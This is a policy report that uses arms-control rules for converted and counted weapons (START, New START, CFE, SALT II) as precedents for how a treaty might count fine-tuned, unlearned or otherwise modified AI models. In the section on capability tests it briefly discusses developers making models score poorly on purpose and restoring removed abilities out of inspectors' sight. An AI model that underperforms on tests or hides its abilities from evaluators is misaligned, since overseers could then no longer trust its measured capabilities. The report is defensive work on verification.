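# Arms control rules for converted and eliminated weapons as a precedent for modified AI models

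## How arms treaties count weapons and how AI models are modified

Many arms control treaties cap the number of weapons a country may hold. Because countries also rebuild their weapons, these treaties need rules for deciding when a rebuilt weapon has become something else. Around the end of the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and European states worked out detailed rules for bombers, missile launchers and tanks, and the United States and Russia revised some of them in 2010. A treaty limiting AI models would quickly run into the same problem, since developers alter models all the time and can do so far more easily than a country can rebuild an aircraft.

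Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the US Air Force altered some of its B-52H long-range bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States then stopped counting them, over Russian objections that the change might be reversible. The same question of whether an altered item still counts would arise if a developer took a large AI model that could give expert help with making a nerve agent and trained it further until it no longer answered questions on the subject.

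The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that bombers a country had fully converted to conventional missions did not count toward the treaty's limits. The treaty still required a converted bomber to be distinguishable from nuclear-armed bombers of the same type, and the two kinds could not normally share an air base. The treaty stopped covering the type only once its owner had converted or eliminated the last nuclear-armed one. No treaty in force limits AI models, so there is no equivalent treaty rule for modified models.

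### Three treaties and where they stand

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, on 31 July 1991. By the time it entered into force in 1994, the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine carried out the Soviet side's obligations. Article II of the *START I Treaty* allowed each side 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. The parties mostly counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile or bomber and multiplying it by how many were deployed. Article II also set sub-limits for the weapons that worried negotiators most, such as 154 for heavy intercontinental missiles. The cuts came in three phases over seven years, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, dates full implementation to 2001. START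 expired in December 2009.

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) on 19 November 1990, and it took effect two years later. It allowed each group of states 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped armoured combat vehicles. To meet these limits, the parties destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons by the mid-1990s, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2025). Giveh and Kimball's *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (2023) gives a total of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, with no cut-off date.

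Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) describes this step as a withdrawal, but Russia gave notice of withdrawal only on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record of the treaty. That day NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023 and the German one on 8 April 2024, and Kazakhstan gave notice of its own in December 2025. These suspensions do not terminate the treaty, as the German Federal Foreign Office stresses, and the parties could in principle start applying it again.

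New START replaced START after a gap of about fourteen months. The United States and Russia signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. Both governments announced that they had met the limits by February 2018. They extended the treaty once, in 2021. Russia suspended its implementation in February 2023, then proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not accept the proposal, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks, but there were still no negotiations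 on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

So none of the three treaties now constrains the United States or Russia. Drafters can still use the texts and the record of how the parties applied them, and the record for the two nuclear treaties is about the best available. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provided for verification. START came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84, though the ranking depends partly on weights the researchers chose. The paper attributes the high scores more to two rivals having equal incentive and ability to demand inspections than to the danger of the weapons. That explanation matters more here than the ranking, because the parties to an AI treaty might not have the same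 symmetry.

### How the parties kept count

A treaty limit caps the number of weapons in a category, and much of the work of setting one is defining the category. For example, New START's ceiling of 800 included launchers with no missile in them and bombers that were out of service. Without that ceiling, either side could have kept a large reserve of empty launchers and filled them after leaving the treaty.

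The parties first exchanged databases of their weapons by number, type and location, then notified each other of any changes. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, that inspectors could look up. Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.

The treaties also let each side check the other's compliance. Each could use its "national technical means", the treaty phrase for a country's own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. Inspectors covered what satellites could not see. New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were for operating bases, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design but not their number. The other eight were for sites holding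 only non-deployed weapons, partly to confirm conversions and eliminations. Each country also held exhibitions to show the other side's inspectors the first item of each type that it had converted.

The parties took disagreements to a standing joint body: the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under START, the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START and the Joint Consultative Group under the CFE Treaty. The drafters knew they could not foresee every modification, so they gave these bodies a role beyond handling complaints. START's Article III left the commission to settle the whole procedure for converting mobile missile launchers, and Article V of New START gave each party the right to raise in the commission any "new kind" of strategic weapon that it thought was emerging.

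### What developers do to a model

The AI models now in wide use consist mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast amount of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can copy and run it.

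Policy proposals often measure a model by its training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training computation, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

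Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data. If a developer fine-tuned the same hypothetical model on 100 million tokens, the rule of thumb would give about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 150,000 times fewer than the original training. Yet fine-tuning can sharply change what a model does. It can teach the model a specialised skill, a style or a habit of refusing certain requests, and it can also undo such a habit.

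Two other changes mostly serve to make models cheaper to run. In pruning, a developer removes weights that seem to contribute little. In quantization, the developer keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. At 16 bits per weight the hypothetical model fills about 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35. Neither change aims at altering what the model can do, though either may do so as a side effect. (Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, is a different matter, since the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights.)

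Unlearning is the closest equivalent to the Air Force's conversion of the B-52H. The developer changes the weights so that the model loses a particular body of knowledge or ability, ideally without harming the rest. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still hold the chemistry in its weights, whereas successful unlearning would remove it. An inspector may not be able to tell the two apart by asking questions, because neither model gives a useful answer.

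All these operations produce what lawyers and engineers call a derivative model. A developer who alters a model normally ends up with two files, the altered one and the original, whereas the Air Force still has only one aircraft after converting a bomber.

### Four questions for any count

Whatever a treaty counts, its drafters have to decide which items count, how much each one counts for, what removes an item from the count and what returns it.

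A treaty must define when a weapon becomes subject to its rules, as well as which weapons do. Under New START, this happened to a missile when it first left the factory, to a submarine's launchers when the submarine was first launched, and to a heavy bomber when its airframe first left the building where it was assembled. An outsider has some chance of seeing most of these events. The chosen moment could also differ between treaties. START counted a new missile silo once builders had poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner, while New START counted it only once they had installed and closed the silo door.

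A treaty could start counting a model at several points, including the start of training, the first saved copy of the finished weights and the public release. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, chooses the earliest. He imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. He argues that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after somebody has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of counting models only at release.

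A treaty can count an item as far fewer weapons than it can carry. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the parties agreed on a number instead. For AI models, the obvious counterpart is training computation. Daley defends it as a near-term measure because large training runs are visible industrial events, but he does not expect it to last. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and reasoning models gain ability from computation used when they answer a question, with no new training run. Models, unlike submarines, can also be copied as files, so a drafter would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one file count as one model or a thousand.

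START's Article III counted a gain in a bomber's capability at once, but counted a loss only after the other side had had a chance to inspect the aircraft. A bomber that gained long-range nuclear cruise missiles moved into the more heavily counted category as soon as it left the workshop. One converted in the other direction moved only after the other side had inspected it or a 20-day inspection window had expired. This principle would suit AI models well, but it is harder to apply to them. An aircraft has to leave a building, while a developer can fine-tune a lost ability back into a model inside a data centre, with no outward sign that distinguishes this from ordinary work.

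### What the existing literature covers

Researchers have drawn lessons for AI from arms control for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that work, lists START among the treaties they use to think about military AI and reports that proposals in this area often target specific, well-defined capabilities. Such a limit raises the question of what happens when a developer removes the capability. Most of the literature has focused on the prior question of whether states could verify an AI agreement at all.

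*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is now most useful as history. It reviews how states verified nuclear non-proliferation, arms limitation and test-ban treaties, and finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of treaty. Its lessons for AI concern training on large numbers of specialised chips. It recommends developing ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets, and building a modest verification system early so that states can expand it later.

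In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cover topics from sharing knowledge of AI risks to regulating AI-enabled weapons. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They also list a model registry and "model fingerprint attestation" among the possible tools. Both could help an inspector check whether a model is the one its owner declared. A conversion rule would need a check of this kind, but identifying a model does not settle whether it should still count after being modified.

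The most recent papers come from Uppsala University in Sweden, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days in April 2026 working through a database of past agreements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose continuous monitoring of chips, electricity and cloud services, backed by on-site inspections. They note that a chemical weapons inspector checks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This difficulty applies directly to modified models. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, come closest to the subject of this report when they observe that a model built for logistics or surveillance can be re-tasked for targeting. Such a change is effectively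 a conversion toward weapons use, which ought to worry a treaty partner. They use it to illustrate dual use, and neither they nor the other Uppsala teams ask what rule should govern it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses when states should relax or end an entire agreement limiting AI development, and START is one of its precedents. None of the treaties it surveys set criteria for deciding when the treaty's purpose had been met. START did, however, specify in detail how a single bomber or launcher could be removed from the count while the treaty remained in force.

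Nobody appears to have applied those item-by-item rules to AI models as of December 2026. One likely reason is that Finke and Daley both use thresholds on training runs. A training run cannot be converted once it is over, but the model remains, as do the derivatives that other people make from it. Under a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, for example, the original training of the hypothetical 70-billion-weight model would fall well above the threshold, and a fine-tuning run that restored its knowledge of nerve agents would fall far below it. An agreement that counted only large runs would miss the fine-tuning unless it also had a rule for the model itself.

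## Attribution: counting an item by its type instead of its contents

A rule for the model itself would have to settle how much each model counts for. Under arms treaties, either inspectors count what each item carries, or the parties use attribution, agreeing on a number or a status for a whole type and applying it to every item of that type, regardless of what each one carries. If a country has tested a type of missile with ten warheads but loaded only six on a particular one, an actual count gives six. Under attribution, that missile counts as the number agreed for its type, which under START was usually the tested maximum, in this case ten.

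The US Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that under START the two sides counted only silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, and assumed that every working launcher held a missile with its full listed load of warheads. This suited satellite monitoring, which can find a silo but cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's commentary on START, says that a warhead under the treaty is "not a physical object, but a unit of account". The treaty called the physical object a "reentry vehicle", meaning the cone that protects a nuclear weapon as it falls back through the atmosphere.

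### How START set the numbers

START, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, counted each missile as carrying the number of reentry vehicles assigned to its type. For types already in service in 1991, a data memorandum attached to the treaty listed these numbers, nearly all of which the two governments had agreed at a summit in December 1987. Under Article III, a new type counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that its owner had flight-tested on it. Every release manoeuvre in a test counted, even if nothing came off the missile, because a country might try to rehearse releasing ten reentry vehicles while carrying only three.

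A country could also test a powerful missile with a small load and keep the spare capacity for later. To prevent this, the treaty set a minimum, informally called the 40 percent rule:

minimum number = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the load a missile can send toward its target. The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Dividing 40 percent of the throw-weight by the weight of that reentry vehicle gives 4.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least four. It would count as four if its owner had tested it with two reentry vehicles, and as six if its owner had tested it with six. On modern missiles, reentry vehicles make up about half of the throw-weight, and fuel, guidance and the release mechanism make up the rest.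 The Soviet Union had some less efficient designs and insisted on 40 percent so that the formula would not overcount their reentry vehicles.

The formula did not automatically cover a missile with a fundamentally new kind of front section. The consultative commission had to decide whether the formula applied. Until then the flight-test number remained in effect, so the missile always had a number.

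For bombers, the agreed numbers were well below the real loads.

| Bomber | Warheads counted under START | Largest load |
|---|---|---|
| American, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 150) | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 180) | 8 | 16 |
| Either side's, equipped only for other nuclear weapons | 1 | 16 or more |

The discount ended above 150 American or 180 Soviet aircraft, and each extra bomber counted as the largest number of weapons that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. An extra B-52H would have counted as 20, though some B-52Hs had equipment for only 12. This was a concession to Soviet negotiators, who worried about how many American cruise missiles the basic rule left out. By the commentary's calculation, the discount could leave 1,500 American weapons and 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted. These figures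 are so close that they more likely came from bargaining than from engineering.

### The same bombers under two treaties

A fleet of 150 American bombers, each with room for 20 nuclear cruise missiles, can carry 3,000 weapons. START counted such a fleet as 1,500 warheads, and New START would count the same unmodified aircraft as 150.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the equivalent American commentary on the later treaty, gives a strategic reason for counting each bomber as only one warhead. Bombers are too slow to be much use in a surprise first strike, so negotiators considered them stabilising and were willing to undercount their weapons. The Congressional Research Service calls the figure of one "an arbitrary number". The day after the signing, the American arms control specialist Christopher Ford (2010) calculated in *The “New START” Agreement* that the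 existing fleet of 60 nuclear bombers would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136, nearly three quarters of the treaty's limit of 1,550. He thought this harmless in itself, but said it invalidated the White House's claim that the treaty cut arsenals by a third.

For missiles, New START dropped attribution and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each one. A country that removed one reentry vehicle from one missile lowered its warhead total by one, whereas under START the same removal would have changed nothing. The parties could use an actual count because they had agreed to inspections. At the start of an inspection, the host gave the inspectors a list showing the number of reentry vehicles on every missile at the base, and only then did the inspectors choose a missile to check.

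Attribution is therefore an agreement about what to count, and an attributed number may be a poor measure of what it stands for. Training computation is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI model is, as people often object, but START's bomber numbers were off by a factor of two or more and the treaty still worked. Each side knew roughly how large the error was, and the error affected both sides about equally and stayed the same from year to year. An attribution rule for models would have particular trouble keeping its error the same from year to year.

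### One member decides for the whole type

START also attributed roles by type. If a country had flight-tested or deployed one ballistic missile of a type to deliver a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as equipped for them, except those that lacked the equipment and that the other side could tell apart from the equipped ones. Some American B-52s carried such missiles, and those that did not received a lower warhead count only if they were distinguishable.

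The rule also worked in the owner's favour. As long as the United States did not flight-test long-range nuclear cruise missiles from a B-2, no B-2 counted as equipped for them.

The rule for cruise missiles was stricter. Any long-range type first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988 counted as nuclear, even if it carried a conventional warhead. A conventionally armed type first tested after that date could count as conventional if it was distinguishable from the nuclear types. The cancelled American missile Tacit Rainbow would have qualified.

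These rules put the burden of proof on the owner. A B-52 counted as a cruise-missile bomber unless the Americans could show otherwise, so an inspector did not have to establish what it carried. As a result, some items counted long after they had lost their nuclear role. Fifty US Peacekeeper silos had been empty since 2005 and 50 Minuteman III silos since 2008, but all of them counted until START expired, as if each still held a missile with its listed warheads. The B-1 bombers also counted until then. They no longer carried nuclear weapons, but the Air Force had never altered them to prevent it.

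### Three ways to attribute a status to a model

A treaty on AI models could attribute a status to each model based on its ancestry, training computation or test results. No treaty has used any of these methods, so the arguments for them rely on analogy and technical evidence.

Under attribution by ancestry, a derivative takes the status of the model it came from. This is the closest match to START's type rules. Inspectors would need to know only where the weights came from, not what the model can do, which makes it hard to cheat by hiding an ability. The drawback is that the status doesn't reflect what the modification did, so two versions of the same model get the same status even if a developer trained one to plan cyberattacks and cut the other down to sort mail.

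Training computation gives odd results for derivative models, although it looks more objective. Drafters would have to include the computation spent on a model's ancestors, because otherwise a fine-tuned model would count for a tiny fraction of what its nearly identical parent does. But then the total can only rise. A developer who runs an unlearning procedure to remove knowledge of nerve agents ends up with a model that counts for slightly more than before, because the procedure itself uses computation. Among the descendants of one model, cumulative computation therefore gives practically the same answer as ancestry, and no modification can remove a model from the count.

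Computation has also become a less reliable way to compare unrelated models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the American developer Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. A treaty could adopt the lower figure, but better algorithms would presumably soon require another revision. The 40 percent rule could stay fixed because missile designers kept giving about the same share of throw-weight to reentry vehicles.

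Developers have been discussing pretraining loss or, in a slightly different form, perplexity as a possible replacement. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He saw advantages in the measure but noted that it is not affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

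The unit of measurement is also a problem. David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Drafters could probably fix this by measuring loss per character on an agreed text. Making loss useful for modified models seems harder. A model whose knowledge of nerve agents had been removed would still predict newspapers, novels and computer code about as well as before, so its loss would barely change.

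### Capability tests as flight tests

START's flight-test rule has a fairly direct counterpart, which is to base a model's status on the best test result any version of it has achieved. Unlike ancestry or computation, this at least concerns what the model can do. But a missile test gives a number that both sides can accept, while an AI model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, an effort researchers call elicitation. Testers can write better instructions, allow more attempts, or supply a better scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model plan its work and use tools.

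In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general office-assistant tasks under three scaffolds. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. One scaffold also came with somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the effect. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

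Older results include a bigger gap. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared a basic set-up with one that had an optimised scaffold, tools and prompts. According to the figures Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on a standard test of repairing real software with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. If a treaty had set its limit at 50 percent, the same weights would have scored above or below it depending on how much elicitation the testers used.

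Measured performance also depends on how many tokens the model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and computer security (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They allowed far more tokens than testers usually do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, each attempt could use 5 million, compared with a published norm of about 64,000. Performance rose substantially on several benchmarks and much less on others. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

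In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for an attack on a computer system, which either works or fails, but less so for somebody trying to make a nerve agent, who may not discover a mistake until very late. A treaty's testers might reasonably allow it when testing for cyberattacks but not when testing for nerve agents.

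*The Capability Frontier* (2026) found across 21 models and 16 benchmarks that taking one answer per question, as is usual, can significantly understate what is achievable, though some of the gain it measured comes from combining different models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, that elicitation made a much bigger difference on certain agentic tasks than moving from one model version to another. If so, a drop in score after a modification could easily come from a less thorough test rather than from the modification.

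A treaty could partly solve this by fixing the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget in an annex, much as START's memorandum fixed warhead numbers. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets, which is better science, but a treaty has to specify one budget. It would need to be large, and the parties would need to raise it from time to time.

Even with an agreed test, two differences between models and missiles weaken the analogy. START prohibited a country from flight-testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, so the number was stable. A model's best score can rise years after its release, with no change to the weights, because somebody writes a better scaffold. Also, a country that had never tested a missile with ten reentry vehicles could not be confident of releasing ten in a war, so not testing put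 it at a disadvantage. A developer who skips a test for dangerous chemistry loses almost nothing, since the model has the ability anyway and the developer can try it out in private. The B-2 rule, under which an untested role did not count, would therefore be a bad rule to copy.

Training computation or loss might still be useful here, because either could provide a minimum, as throw-weight did in the 40 percent rule. A model would count as at least as capable as other models of similar computation and date, or of similar loss, even if its own test results were suspiciously poor. A developer would therefore gain much less by making a model test badly on purpose. The parties would have to update the table regularly, and the minimum could still miss a specialised ability.

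The words "any version" also raise the question of whether to count versions modified by third parties. START never faced this question because no third party ever modified a Minuteman. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger can fine-tune them for cyberattacks and post a high score. Under START's type rule, that score would raise the status of the original and of every other derivative that inspectors could not tell apart from it. This is probably the right result, even if it may look unfair to the developer, because the stranger has shown what anyone with the weights could do with a little further training.

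### Once covered, always covered

The strictest form of attribution by ancestry would keep a covered model, and everything made from it, covered permanently. Such a rule needs no tests, and nobody has to decide whether a developer has really removed an ability. These are serious advantages if removal often fails or is easy to undo.

Counting by type leads to overcounting. Suppose a country has ten covered models, the most a treaty allows, and each has 200 derivatives, mostly spam filters, translation tools and the like. If every derivative counts, the country has 2,010 items against a limit of ten. The drafters could count each family of models as one item, which brings the total back to ten, but then a derivative trained specially for cyberattacks adds nothing to the total. Overcounting matters less in a treaty that imposes duties, such as guarding the weights or reporting transfers, instead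 of a numerical limit, though inspectors would still spend much of their time on spam filters.

The overcount would also grow, because countries scrap bombers as they wear out, but model files do not age and developers keep building on old ones. START's nearest equivalent was its treatment of the older cruise missiles, where the drafters limited the harsh rule to types first tested before a fixed date. A treaty on AI models could similarly apply "once covered, always covered" only to a closed list of especially dangerous models and provide some way for the rest to leave coverage. Even then, the rule would miss a model distilled from a listed one.

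The strongest argument against a general rule of this kind is that if a model counts the same with or without its knowledge of nerve agents, the treaty gives its owner no reason to remove that knowledge. START's drafters faced a similar problem with missiles that carried fewer warheads than their listed number, and they allowed limited credit.

### Limited credit for a reduction

A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile, which negotiators called "downloading", but only for certain existing types. The reductions could not total more than 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could use the allowance for its Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could use it for two types in addition to the SS-N-18, a submarine missile whose warhead number it had already reduced.

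For missiles other than the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, each side could take credit for removing at most 500 warheads in total and four per missile. Land-based missiles of the same type but with different numbers of warheads could not share a base, and submarines carrying such missiles could not share an ocean. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. A country that reduced an existing land-based missile to six warheads under these general rules could not deploy a new land-based type with more than six.

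The SS-N-18 shows how much these counts depended on negotiation. In 1987 the two sides agreed to count each missile as seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviet Union said it had reduced every missile to three warheads and destroyed the old platforms, and its foreign minister confirmed this in a letter. The United States accepted the lower number, but the four warheads removed from each deployed missile still counted against the Soviet allowance of 1,250 removals.

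The platform rule was weaker than it sounds. START did not define the platform, each country decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty had no procedure for checking that the country had destroyed it. The overall cap on removed warheads provided better protection. If a country at the limit of 6,000 warheads had removed as many as the treaty allowed and then put them all back, it would have had 7,250, about a fifth too many. That excess would have been serious, but the other side could calculate its maximum size in advance.

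A treaty on models could borrow the cap by letting each country claim a lower status for only a few modified models at a time. It could copy the basing rule by requiring developers to keep reduced and unreduced versions on separate computer systems. It could also refuse credit to a developer who removes an ability from one model while introducing another that has it. But the cap would offer less protection than it did for missiles, because putting a warhead back on a missile adds only one warhead, while a developer who restores an ability to a single model can make as many copies as there are machines to run them. A cap on modified models would limit how many separate reductions could fail, but the treaty would still need some limit on copies or on the computers running them.

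## How large a change makes a new type

Counting by type works only if the parties can decide when an altered item no longer belongs to its original type. Engineers regularly replace a missile's old fuel, improve its guidance or lengthen its motor. If every such change produced a new type, the parties would have to agree on new warhead numbers every few months. But if no change did, a country could rebuild a missile piece by piece into a different weapon and still count it under the old number.

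START, New START and the earlier SALT II treaty all set thresholds for how large a change makes a new type. The American and Soviet leaders signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would observe it.

### The tests in three treaties

All three treaties compared a missile with earlier ones on a short list of physical characteristics. A large enough difference in any one row of this table made a new type.

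| Characteristic | SALT II (1979) | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference | Any difference |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any difference | Any difference | Any difference |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more | More than 3% |
| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more | More than 3% |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more | No test |
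| Throw-weight | More than 5% | Increase of 21% or more, with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length | No test |

The START column follows the treaty's annex of definitions, the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. Under START and New START, length could refer to either the first stage or the whole missile without its front section, and diameter referred to the first stage.

The percentages differ partly because the treaties gave owners opposite incentives. SALT II banned new types of land-based long-range missile, apart from one light type for each side, so a country that changed a missile wanted it to count as the old type. A low threshold made that harder. START allowed new types and gave each one a warhead number based on its own flight tests, so a country could escape the old number by calling a missile new. START's drafters therefore wanted new-type status to be hard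 to get. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* says the intent was to require "significant effort" from the owner, including engineering development and flight tests.

START had several other rules against weak claims that a missile was a new type. A new type had to differ from every type already declared, though it could differ from one in diameter and from another in fuel. Moving an existing missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type. The missile then counted as both land-based and submarine-launched, and it kept its old warhead number. The nearest AI equivalent is a developer putting unchanged weights into a new product. If a country based its claim on launch weight, the other side could weigh both missiles, using a method that the consultative commission had to settle before deployment began.

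According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, negotiators chose New START's 3 percent threshold to match the tolerance for measurements at exhibitions and inspections. A missile within 3 percent of its declared dimensions counted as confirmed, and one outside that range was a different missile for the treaty's purposes. The parties could accept such a small threshold because inspectors now counted the actual reentry vehicles, so a new type no longer meant a new warhead number.

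### Small changes that add up

A threshold also needs a fixed baseline. If the parties compare each version of a missile only with the version before it, an owner can change the missile as much as it likes through small steps that each stay below the threshold.

The treaties kept countries from making a large change in small steps by measuring each change from a fixed starting point. SALT II compared missiles with those flight-tested by 1 May 1979. START compared them with the declared types, so two successive 6 percent increases in length would have crossed the 10 percent threshold, though neither would have alone. SALT II likewise let a country enlarge a silo by at most 32 percent of its original volume, and for the older silos "original" meant the dimensions on 26 May 1972.

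START's rule on throw-weight is the clearest example. The State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* barred each side from increasing the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent of its initial value. If a missile starts at 1,000 kilograms, two successive increases of 8 percent bring it to 1,080 and then about 1,166 kilograms, which the treaty allows. A third increase, also 8 percent, brings it to about 1,260 kilograms, above the ceiling of 1,210.

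This ceiling and the new-type test used the same figure for throw-weight increase. A missile whose throw-weight had grown by 30 percent could qualify as a new type if its first stage was also at least 5 percent longer or shorter. If the missile was otherwise unchanged, it remained an existing type and exceeded the ceiling. An owner therefore couldn't make a large hidden improvement and then choose whether to call the missile new or existing.

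These rules measured the missile itself rather than the work that had gone into it, so if an owner lengthened a missile and later shortened it again, there was no net change. AI law mostly measures the computation spent on a modification, which makes a series of small changes harder to deal with.

### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile, in October 1982 and told the United States that this was the one new type SALT II allowed it. On 8 February 1983, the Soviet Union tested the SS-25, a single-warhead missile that could travel on a truck, from the same site. When the United States objected, Soviet officials replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile first tested in 1965, of which they had deployed only 60.

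The claim had some basis, since both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel. The dispute was therefore about the 5 percent limits, especially the one on throw-weight. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists, an American group that studies nuclear policy, published a detailed account of the case. It reported that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch weight or throw-weight, because the missile was tested when American surveillance was weaker. The Soviet Union was also encrypting much of the radio data from the SS-25's tests, and American ships near the impact area had been out of operation for at least one of them. The Federation thought the Soviet Union had violated the spirit of SALT II, but that no one could call the SS-25 a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above 5 percent.

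American officials had been cautious too. President Reagan said in March 1983 that it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. But his February 1985 directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, cited two years of tests as convincing evidence that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The Soviet news agency Tass replied that no second new type existed and that the United States was presenting the old SS-13 as a new missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

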